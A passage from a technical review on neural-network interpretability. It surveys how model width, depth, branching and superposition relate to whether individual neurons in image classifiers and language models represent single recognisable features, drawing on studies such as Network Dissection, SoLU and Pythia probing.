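Making the ordinary model 32 times wider raised accuracy by about 0.10, and limiting the number of active neurons at that width raised it by another 0.20. All 20 neurons the team inspected by hand had a recognisable meaning, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

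The new examples include some where the neuron does not fire, which the 2022 evaluators saw only if they happened to appear near a strong activation. However, the active examples are skewed towards strong activations. The test may also be easier for neurons that seldom fire. Bricken and colleagues had criticised an earlier automated score for this, because for rarely active features it mainly tests whether a description can separate large activations from zero. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but it is unlikely to be only an artefact, because the hand inspection covered several levels of activation.

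Unlike SoLU with LayerNorm, this design needs eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Across 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons, Korznikov and colleagues found that making the layer about 2.3 times wider could offset a reduction from 64 active neurons to 8. These small models were trained on very simple text, and nobody knows whether the same ratio holds for models that need far more features.

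Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the ordinary layer took on parts of about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron mixed body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. This fits the idea that polysemantic neurons result from squeezing many features into a narrow layer. But the ordinary layer had fewer neurons and also no limit on how many could be active, so the experiment does not show which change mattered more.

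Barez and colleagues conclude instead from SoLU that restricting a single part of the network may not remove the incentive for superposition, which they see as a reason to constrain the network as a whole. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by setting most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For 20 simple tasks in Python code, the smallest set of connections sufficient for each task was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Some, but not all, of the neurons they checked had a single meaning across the whole training data. Such models are extremely inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. That is about a thousandth of the size at which SoLU's advantage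 became doubtful.

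## Width, depth and branches in image classifiers

The SoLU ratings depended on people reading passages of text. With images, a program can do part of this work, because people have already outlined and named the objects in tens of thousands of photographs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used such outlines for an early comparison of architectures.

The networks they studied are convolutional. A neuron in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of values instead of a single value. The whole map counts as one neuron, so a layer's width is its number of maps.

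### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Bau and colleagues merged several labelled image collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. These are colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. For each neuron, they found the threshold that its values exceed at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. The areas above this threshold form the neuron's mask, which they compared with the outline of every concept:

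IoU = pixels in both the mask and the concept / pixels in either

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and the sums run over all the relevant images. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04.

This rule is lenient. Suppose a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 2,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The IoU is 200/2,800, or 0.07, so the neuron counts as a dog detector even though 80% of its mask lies outside the dogs. A neuron that meets the rule for several concepts gets only the label with the highest score, so polysemantic neurons can count as detectors too. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) later tested neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two networks, and found that these neurons often missed the object or fired when it was absent.

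The automatic labels roughly match what people see. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a 2012 network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for neurons that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

The main result for each layer is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one neuron matches. Ten neurons that detect dogs therefore add only one to the total.

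### Four architectures

ResNet had the largest number of unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues concluded that deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability, but the ranking only partly follows depth, since VGG came ahead of the deeper GoogLeNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, the team's slides, lists 5 convolutional layers for AlexNet, 16 for VGG, 22 for GoogLeNet and more than 100 for ResNet.

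The layers also differ in width. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, from the same year, Zhou, Bau and Torralba give exact counts of object detectors for the shallowest and deepest networks. They trained each network on ImageNet, which contains photographs of 1,000 classes of object, and on Places, which contains photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts.

| Network and training data | Neurons in the layer | Object detectors | Share of neurons | Different objects |
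|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 19% | 21 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 42% | 75 |
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 32% | 40 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 38% | 84 |

ResNet's layer has eight times as many neurons as AlexNet's but detects only two to four times as many different objects. Most of the extra detectors duplicate a label, and ResNet has about 10 neurons per object while AlexNet has 2. Some of these duplicates may represent finer features for which Broden has no separate labels. For example, the most common label in networks trained on ImageNet was "dog", and neurons for different breeds would probably all get that label.

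The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of depth from that of width. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) divided the number of unique detectors by the number of neurons, and by that measure VGG came first instead of ResNet. The training data also matter. The share of neurons that detect objects was only slightly higher in ResNet than in AlexNet when the networks were trained on Places, but more than twice as high when they were trained on ImageNet.

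The evidence about a layer's position is clearer. In every architecture tested, early layers had mostly colour and texture detectors, and later layers had more object and scene detectors. Zhou and colleagues think this suggests that depth encourages more complex concepts. The pattern shows that a network needs several layers to build an object detector, but not that a network with 152 layers has a larger share of dedicated neurons than one with 16.

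### A wider AlexNet

Bau and colleagues also varied width within one architecture. They widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons and trained the network on Places. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but the layer had many more detectors and many more unique detectors. Widening it further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors.

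Besides increasing width, the first step removed the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones in standard AlexNet. The wide version instead averaged each map over the image and connected the averages directly to the output classes. Each neuron then affects the class scores directly, which could itself favour neurons that match recognisable concepts. Zhou and colleagues later widened all the earlier convolutional layers except the first and found more unique detectors throughout, but this network also lacked the fully connected layers.

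The levelling-off after 768 neurons is harder to attribute to that change. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes. The second explanation resembles what happened in the small networks of Jermyn and colleagues, where the loss stopped improving much once there were more neurons than features. Alternatively, the wider layers may have learned new features that have no label of their own in Broden.

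### Batch normalisation and dropout

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of training images. Adding it to AlexNet greatly reduced the number of unique detectors, while accuracy on Places rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Three copies of the original network with different starting weights had similar numbers of unique detectors, so random variation probably doesn't explain the drop.

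Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling in batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, though this is only an intuition. Batch normalisation still treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't make all directions equivalent. Networks that use it can also have many unique detectors, since ResNet-152 uses it throughout and had the most of all.

Removing dropout lowered accuracy to 49.2% and produced more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. In AlexNet, dropout acts on the fully connected layers, not on the convolutional layer that the team measured, so the result shows that how later layers are trained can affect which features an earlier layer learns. The experiment doesn't test whether dropout makes a layer store each feature redundantly on several of its own neurons.

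### Rotating a layer without changing the outputs

A network's neurons might match concepts simply because concepts are easy to find in any direction. Earlier work had supported this idea, finding no difference between single neurons and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested it by applying a random rotation to the 256 values in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The network's outputs stay the same if the later layers first undo the rotation. But each rotated coordinate is a mixture of all 256 neurons, and one can run Network Dissection on these mixtures as if they were neurons.

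The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places, the number of unique detectors fell in both networks.

If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the count would have stayed about the same. Features in AlexNet therefore line up with neurons much more than they would by chance, as expected from the symmetry argument. The fifth of detectors that survived is a useful baseline for roughly how many concepts the lenient IoU rule finds in arbitrary directions. The test gives no information about superposition, because a rotation does not affect it.

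Alignment also seems to matter little for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones from new starting weights, with or without a random rotation between the two sets. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

### People's understanding of single units

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people about individual units and found that those in larger networks were no easier to understand. They began with the idea that units in a larger model should be easier to understand because the model can give more features a unit of their own instead of storing them in superposition.

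They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Four of these differed mainly in width or depth: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers, and DenseNet-201. The others included a vision transformer, models trained on 400 million images with captions, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input. From each model, the team drew 84 units at random, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it. (Some were coordinates of a residual stream rather than neurons.)

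For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then saw two new images, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Thirty people judged each unit, and the team analysed 76,000 responses that passed its quality checks.

All nine models scored about 80%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. No model beat GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored lower. In most models, units in later layers were no easier to understand than units in early layers, but they were easier in the two models trained on captioned images. The experiment was sized to detect differences of 10 percentage points, so width or depth could still have a smaller effect.

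The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. Scores dropped sharply when the team made the task slightly harder for ResNet-50 and its counterpart trained on captioned images, by taking the two new images from the 99th percentile of activation and its opposite end rather than from the very extremes. As with the SoLU ratings, a unit's strongest responses were a poor guide to the rest.

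Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, also found that participants could use the weakly activating images to rule out a wrong answer. They repeated the task for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer. Subtracting these new baselines from the original scores of 83% and 80% leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which puts the transformer ahead.

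The reversal depends on how one corrects the scores for the baseline. Suppose participants understand a unit in some fraction of trials and otherwise score at the baseline. That fraction is (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) for the transformer, or about 57% for both. Under this assumption, the models still hardly differ, even though their original scores were not directly comparable.

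### Why counts rise while ratings stay flat

The two studies measured different quantities. The number of unique detectors can grow because a layer has more neurons, even if the average neuron is no easier to understand. For example, a network with 100 neurons, 40 of which match different concepts, has fewer unique detectors than one with 1,000 neurons, 100 of which do, but a random sample of its neurons would score higher. The figures for Places fit this explanation quite well, since ResNet detected twice as many different objects as AlexNet with a similar share of its neurons.

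This cannot be the whole explanation, because the share also rose on ImageNet, from 19% to 42%. The choice of models also matters, because Zimmermann and colleagues did not test AlexNet, which had the fewest unique detectors in the 2017 comparison. Their oldest model, GoogLeNet, was already much deeper than AlexNet. They also sampled units from many layers, while Bau and colleagues compared architectures only by their last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common.

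The two methods also measure different properties. Network Dissection requires a neuron to fire in the right part of the image and match a labelled concept. In the test with people, participants can recognise a pattern that has no label, but they can also pick the right image without knowing which part of it activates the neuron. Neither method tests whether a neuron is dedicated to one feature.

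An average can also hide differences at the extremes. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results and makes it feasible to test far more units. According to Colin and colleagues, the models differed mainly in how many very hard-to-interpret units they had, which the 2024 study linked to superposition. A sample of 84 units per model would contain few of these.

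### Newer vision transformers

If superposition affects some models more than others, comparing neurons may hide differences between the models' features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* therefore compares features that sparse autoencoders extracted from six vision transformers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), blinded raters found such features easier to interpret than raw neurons at every layer of three vision transformers. However, comparing extracted features doesn't show whether features line up with neurons. An earlier study by the same group, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), discusses the choice between neurons and extracted features at length.

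Participants saw examples of what activates a feature, with the active regions marked, and then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In a second task, they described the feature in words. The team measured how well the descriptions fitted the images and how much they agreed across participants.

Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images and have the same depth, but ViT-B's residual stream is twice as wide (768 dimensions against 384). People located ViT-B's features more accurately (86 against 80.3), and their descriptions of them agreed slightly more (0.519 against 0.493). The descriptions fitted the images almost equally well (0.273 against 0.274). This is at most weak evidence that width helps. ViT-B's autoencoder also had twice as many features, since each autoencoder had ten per dimension.

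The training method had a larger effect than width. The other four models have the same width and depth as ViT-B but learned from captions or unlabelled images, and they scored between 71 and 79.7 on the clicking task. Those scores are 6 to 15 points lower than ViT-B's, while halving the width lowered the score by about 6 points. Across the six models, people did better when features were active in small, well-defined regions. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual units in 2023 and found none.

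### Splitting a layer into branches

Some image classifiers divide their layers into branches, which are groups of neurons that cannot exchange information until a later layer joins them. This removes many connections. Two successive layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 connections between them, but splitting each layer into two branches of 50 leaves only 5,000.

Branches can also make a neuron's position in a layer matter. In an ordinary fully connected network, reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights doesn't change the output, so nothing pushes related features to be near each other. With branches, a later neuron can combine two features only if both are in its own branch. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) proposes that this creates a feedback loop in training: the first half of a branch learns features that are useful to the second half, and the second half learns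 to use the features available to it.

AlexNet is the oldest example. Its designers split the early layers in two to train the network on two graphics processors. Neurons on one branch came to detect black-and-white edges and stripes, while those on the other detected mostly broad patches of colour.

Voss and colleagues found much more precise grouping in later layers of GoogLeNet (which they call InceptionV1). The network has nine blocks with four branches each. In one layer, all 9 neurons that distinguish colour from black and white were in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If neurons were assigned at random, the probability of this would be below 1 in 100 million. In the next layer, all 30 neurons related to curves were in a branch with 96 of 480 neurons, and the corresponding probability is below 1 in 10²⁰. The team presumably chose these categories after looking at the neurons,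 which makes the probabilities too low, but they are so small that chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Besides chance, window size might explain the specialisation. These branches cover larger areas of the image than their neighbours, with windows of 5 by 5 positions instead of 3 by 3 or 1 by 1, and a larger window may suit curves. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features, yet the 5-by-5 branch specialises in colour in one and in curves in the other. Window size alone therefore cannot explain the pattern, but it may still influence which branch gets which features.

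The grouping in AlexNet's first layer is easier to interpret. It appeared again when the team retrained AlexNet, when they split the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained those networks on Places instead of ImageNet. The evidence for grouping in later layers is weaker. The team reports that branches specialising in curves seem common, but it has studied only one carefully. AlexNet's later layers had only small clusters of related neurons, which were hard to tell from noise.

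The same groups may recur partly because ordinary networks already contain them. Voss and colleagues studied the weights between the first two layers of GoogLeNet, which have no branches. They ignored the weights' signs and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in how the neurons connect. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This held for networks trained on ImageNet and on Places.

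If the second pattern is real, a layer with more branches should also divide features among them by level of detail. The team trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, and the branches divided roughly as expected. One detected fine black-and-white patterns, another mostly black-and-white patterns of medium detail, a third colour patterns of medium detail, and the fourth coarse colour patterns.

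Branches thus affect which features are grouped together, but grouped features need not align with single neurons. A branch can specialise in curves even if each of its neurons responds to several kinds of curve. The study did not compare the number of polysemantic neurons with and without branches.

Voss and colleagues also apply the idea to depth. A ResNet has a residual stream, as a transformer does, so one can view its successive blocks partly as parallel branches. They report that blocks specialise in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, perhaps because a block's exact position matters less there. If they are right, adding layers to a very deep network can have some of the same effect as adding branches, and different kinds of features would mix mainly in the residual stream. The team therefore expects the residual stream's coordinates to be unusually polysemantic, but did not measure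 this.

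## Width in language models of different sizes

The image classifiers left open whether a wider network has a larger share of dedicated neurons or simply more neurons. Language models allow another test, because developers release families of models that differ mainly in size. But the models in a family rarely differ in width alone. These are the seven Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues probed:

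| Parameters | Layers | Residual stream width | Neurons per MLP layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| 160 million | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

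From the smallest model to the largest, the number of layers grows about fivefold, the residual stream and the MLP layers each become eight times wider, and the total number of neurons grows 43-fold. An MLP layer always has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so comparing the models cannot separate the effects of the two widths either. All seven models trained on the same text in the same order, which rules out differences in the data. Some pairs have the same depth, such as the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but the study relates its results to total size instead of comparing these pairs.

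### Phrases on shared neurons in early layers

Tokens are often poor units of meaning. "Social security" means something different from either of its words, and "Harvard" without a space before it becomes the two tokens "Har" and "vard". Many neurons in the early layers of the SoLU models combine such tokens into words and phrases. A model could use far more phrases than it has neurons, so phrases are a natural candidate for superposition.

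The phrase neurons in Pythia respond to many unrelated phrases, but a few of them together can still identify one phrase. In an early layer, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that respond to "social security" and mostly don't respond to its two words in other combinations. Each also responds to other phrases, in some cases more strongly. Those other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three values separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. If each neuron fired for a random 1% of phrases, all three would fire together for only 1 phrase in a million.

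Features for two-word phrases are well suited to sharing dimensions because only one such phrase can end at a given token. In the small autoencoder, two features that shared a dimension caused errors only when both were present, which never happens with two such phrases. A feature such as "this text is French" is harder to store this way. It builds up from many small clues, so a weak activation could be either interference or weak evidence of French.

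Rotation could also spread phrases over several neurons. To check this, the team looked at four early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model and, in each, compared the 50 neurons that best predicted a phrase with the 50 best of a set of random directions. The neurons predicted the phrases better, so the features do not simply lie at random angles to the neuron axes. The claim that features outnumber neurons rests on a counting argument instead of a measurement. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons and probably recognises the names of more people than that.

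Heavy sharing should also leave large weights and very negative biases. Suppose a layer has to store n features in two dimensions, and exactly one is present at a time. The network can space their directions evenly around a circle and use a negative bias to remove the readings of the absent ones. With 5 features, this works if each direction has a squared length of 1.45 and the bias is −0.45. The present feature then reads 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours read exactly 0. With 100 features, the neighbours are much closer, so the squared length has to be about 507 and the bias about −506.

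Pythia's early layers have this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. In the calculation, each feature has its own output neuron, so the result describes superposition in the residual stream that the neurons read from. Other causes could also produce the same weights.

### Context neurons in middle layers

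In middle layers, the team found neurons that seem dedicated to the kind of text a token belongs to. One fires on French, another on US patent documents. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code.

To test what such neurons do, the team fixed one neuron's output at zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed, which is good evidence that these neurons matter mainly for their own context.

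The 40-fold difference between 8% and 0.2% is harder to interpret. It is close to the 43-fold difference in the number of neurons, but two figures are too few to establish a pattern. The larger model might have several French neurons that compensate when one is removed, or separate neurons for finer features of French. It might also recognise French in other ways, such as through attention. Removing neurons one at a time cannot distinguish these explanations, but removing groups of them might. Neither percentage measures how specific a neuron is to French, because removing a neuron that also had other uses could reduce performance on French text just as much.

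Gurnee and colleagues think the context neurons are monosemantic but consider this extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. These could be exceptions or signs that the true feature differs slightly from its label. A rare second feature would be even harder to notice, because random samples and average losses would probably not reveal a neuron's response to something that occurs once in a million tokens.

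*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports the contrast between early and later layers. Transcoders are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features can read from and write to any directions. The paper defines a "neuron feature" as one that reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron in the original layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up almost none of the feature activations in early layers and more than half from about the middle of the model onwards.

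The study suggests that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful to the transcoder. But the number of neuron features in early layers also depends on the transcoder's initialization and training, so failing to find these features is weaker evidence than finding them.

### Features that change with size

For each feature and model, Gurnee and colleagues found the best k-neuron probe in any layer. Averaged over features and models, the best single neuron had an F1 of about 0.83, and eight well-chosen neurons reached about 0.89. A single random neuron scored 0.57 and eight random ones 0.76, so a moderately high score does not show that a feature is concentrated in a few neurons.

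On average, features became more concentrated as the models grew, but not all features followed the average:

- Programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupation, needed fewer neurons in larger models.
- Parts of speech and two-word phrases were about equally concentrated at every size.
- Some of the simplest features of the text itself were most concentrated in the smallest models.

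The team proposes two explanations for this. First, models may learn features roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss, so larger models add rarer ones. Every model in the family would then represent parts of speech, but only the larger ones would have neurons for facts about people. Second, a larger model may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which makes the broad feature look less concentrated.

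A larger model also has more neurons to choose from. Even if neurons were equally good detectors on average in both models, the best of 524,288 would probably score higher than the best of 12,288. Because the team tested its probes on new data, the higher score would mean that this one neuron really is a better detector, but the typical neuron could be as polysemantic as in the smaller model.

The labels can also be misleading. Neurons that the probes identified with types of athlete responded to almost anything about the sport, and the one for ice hockey players seems to respond to Canada. Removing individual neurons for facts about people had very little effect on the model's ability to classify those people. The model may compute the fact elsewhere or represent it across several neurons.

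Some features are spread across many neurons. When the team looked for a neuron that responds to false statements, probes that used only a few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The team suspects that even this probe detected endings that were improbable under the model, rather than falsehood.

### Neurons that split

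Elhage and colleagues saw several cases where one neuron in a small SoLU model seemed to become several in a larger one. The small model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, while the larger one had neurons for particular characters in these numbers, such as "3". The small model also had a neuron for tokens that exist in English but are German in context, while the larger one had separate neurons for particular tokens of this kind, such as "die". The team noticed these patterns while exploring the models and did not investigate them in detail.

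Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small Pythia model might have one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. They offer this as a possible explanation of the probing results and did not trace such a split from one model to another. To look for splits, they propose testing whether a few neurons in a larger model together predict the value of one neuron in a smaller model.

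Splitting can make a probe's score fall even though every neuron is dedicated. Suppose a small model's neuron fires for all text in capitals and nothing else, so its F1 is 1. In the larger model, three neurons each cover a third of the cases and never fire wrongly. The best single neuron now has a precision of 1 but a recall of only ⅓, which gives

F1 = 2 × 1 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5

A probe with three neurons would still score 1. The larger model would have two more dedicated neurons than the smaller one, but anyone who counted them with k = 1 would conclude that it had one fewer.

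Splitting also shows why extra neurons may do little to separate unrelated features. In this example, all the new neurons represent finer versions of a feature that already had its own neuron, and polysemantic neurons elsewhere in the layer still represent the same mix of features. The number of features a model could usefully represent has no obvious limit, since one can nearly always divide a feature further.

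### Overlap and loss in a wider residual stream

A wider model could also perform better because its features interfere less, whether or not any of them has its own neuron. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* develops this explanation for the residual stream. It starts from the average overlap between two directions of length 1 in m dimensions. If the directions are random, we can turn the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The dot product is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's m coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/m:

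average of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² = 1/m

The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, which is about 0.002 with 512 dimensions and 0.00024 with 4,096. When feature i is present at strength 1, the reading for an absent feature j is wᵢ · wⱼ, so its squared error averages 1/m. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss from interference. Arranging the directions better hardly helps if features far outnumber dimensions. With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least 0.00098 in any arrangement, while the average for random directions is 0.001.

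The prediction holds only under certain conditions. The team trained autoencoders in which the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means that a few features are much more common than the rest. If superposition was strong, so that every feature had a direction, the loss fell as 1/m raised to a power of about

max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The exponent is 1 for α up to 1.5 and rises to 2 at α = 2. When superposition is weak, the exponent is about α − 1 for α above 1. Doubling the width at α = 1.2 would then reduce the loss by only 13%, instead of halving it.

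To explain the rule for strong superposition, the team divides the features into two groups. The most common features, about m²/2 of them, can have nearly perpendicular directions, and the rarer ones crowd together. The loss from the first group falls as 1/m. The loss from the crowded group should fall with the group's total frequency, which is proportional to 1/m^(2(α−1)). The measured exponent follows the loss that falls faster, although the slower one would dominate in wide networks if the two were simply added. The team describes the rule as an observation and says it cannot predict exactly where one exponent replaces the other.

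To apply the theory to language models, the team treated each token as a feature and examined the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream vector into a score for every token. This matrix has one row per token. The models came from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families and had between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. Token frequencies gave an α close to 1, for which the theory predicts an exponent of 1. Every token had a row of substantial length, even though tokens far outnumber dimensions. In the toy models, this pattern is the sign of strong superposition.

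The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were noisy and the team did not fit a line to them. This trend is weaker support than it may seem, because the rows of an untrained head with random weights would also follow it.

For the loss itself, the team fitted

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

where C and the exponent a are the same for all models. The constant L₀ represents the loss that more width would not remove, for example because a sentence can continue in several ways. It has a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size. This is close to the predicted 50%.

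The wider models were also deeper. Their parameter counts grew roughly as m^2.5, and since the count is roughly proportional to depth times m², depth grew approximately as the square root of width. The exponent of 0.91 therefore describes the combined effect of width and depth. The team argues that designers choose a depth at which the two sources of loss are roughly balanced, so both should fall at similar rates. This is plausible, but the team has no separate measurement of either source in these models.

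The team also derives an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models by multiplying the known exponent for parameter count, 0.35, by 2.52 to convert it to an exponent for width. Any other property that grew in proportion to width would have the same exponent, so this agreement adds little evidence that interference is the cause.

Shi and colleagues point out that the 1/m prediction assumes features point about equally in all directions, and that the study did not measure any intermediate layer. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how altering the width or the feature statistics changes the loss. Intermediate layers matter because a token is a simple feature with a known row in the head, while the features an intermediate layer computes are unknown and may have very different frequencies.

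If the explanation is right, a wider residual stream improves predictions while all its features continue to overlap, without any neuron having to become more dedicated. The team suggests that encouraging superposition could help smaller models match larger ones, whereas the designers of SoLU were trying to discourage it.

### More dedicated neurons or a larger share

The ratings of ordinary models in the SoLU test are the most direct evidence on whether the share of dedicated neurons grows with model size. Evaluators marked about one third of neurons as interpretable at every size, so larger models had many more interpretable neurons. The evaluators could have missed a change in how neurons behave when they fire weakly.

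In newer models, the share of transcoder features that are neuron features appears to rise with model size. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports shares of 3.6%, 7.2%, 10.7% and 17.7% in four Gemma models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the share rose from 5.9% to 37.1%.

The study attributes the overall rise to the number of neurons, since the transcoders had the same number of features for every model. Suppose a transcoder has 262,000 features and finds an average of 2.5 features for each neuron, as one of them did for the neurons it matched. A layer with 10,000 neurons would have 25,000 neuron features, or about 10% of the total. A layer with 20,000 neurons would have twice as many, or about 19%, even if the average neuron were no more dedicated.

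Finding a neuron feature also doesn't prove that the neuron is dedicated to it. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron. Judged by their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to tell apart from one another as transcoder features were. When the examples came from the whole range of activation, neurons became noticeably harder to tell apart, while transcoder features were less affected. The main weakness of the 2022 ratings therefore still applies to neurons in current models.

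The same study tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best neuron for each could usually distinguish it very well. The average AUC, the probability that a random example with the phrase scores higher than one without it, was 0.988. But in the dense models, where every neuron takes part on every token, the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, compared with 75.6% of the time for transcoder features. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. The dense models therefore still seem to spread phrases over shared neurons, as the much smaller Pythia models did in 2023.

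Arora and colleagues report that results from Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters also support their findings on small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They did not measure whether the larger Gemma model has a greater share of dedicated neurons.

The small story models of Korznikov and colleagues give a cleaner test of MLP width, because their ordinary models had the same depth and residual stream width. They made the MLP layers 32 times wider, compared with an eightfold difference between the smallest and largest Pythia models. The extra width made neurons somewhat easier to describe, but most were still hard to describe.

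## Computing with shared neurons over several layers

Neurons may stay hard to describe even in wide layers because sharing neurons among features helps a network compute features as well as store them. Most of the small networks described so far only had to reproduce their input. An MLP layer also builds new features from old ones, such as "French legal text" from "this text is French" and "about law", and later layers build on the results. Theoretical studies of how wide a layer must be to compute new features mostly use features that are either present (1) or absent (0). Their standard task is to compute the AND of two features, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise.

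### A narrow store and a wide computation

Storing features takes few dimensions because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, work out the width of a vector that stores n features along random directions, of which k are present at a time. For every pair of features, a separate unit reads this vector and outputs the pair's AND. With the best choice of bias, all the outputs are very likely to be correct if the vector has more than about

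k (3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

dimensions. (The formula is exact only in the limit of very many features.) For a million features with ten present at a time, this gives about 1,400 dimensions. A second million features would add only about 30.

A narrow vector can store a million features, but those features form about 500 billion pairs. If computing the AND of each pair needed a dedicated neuron, computing would take far more width than storing.

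### All pairwise ANDs from random connections

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that each neuron can help compute the ANDs of many pairs of features. A neuron dedicated to features x₁ and x₂ would compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is exactly their AND. A shared neuron has a weight of 1 for a random selection of features, a weight of 0 for the rest and a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two of its selected features are present. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features.

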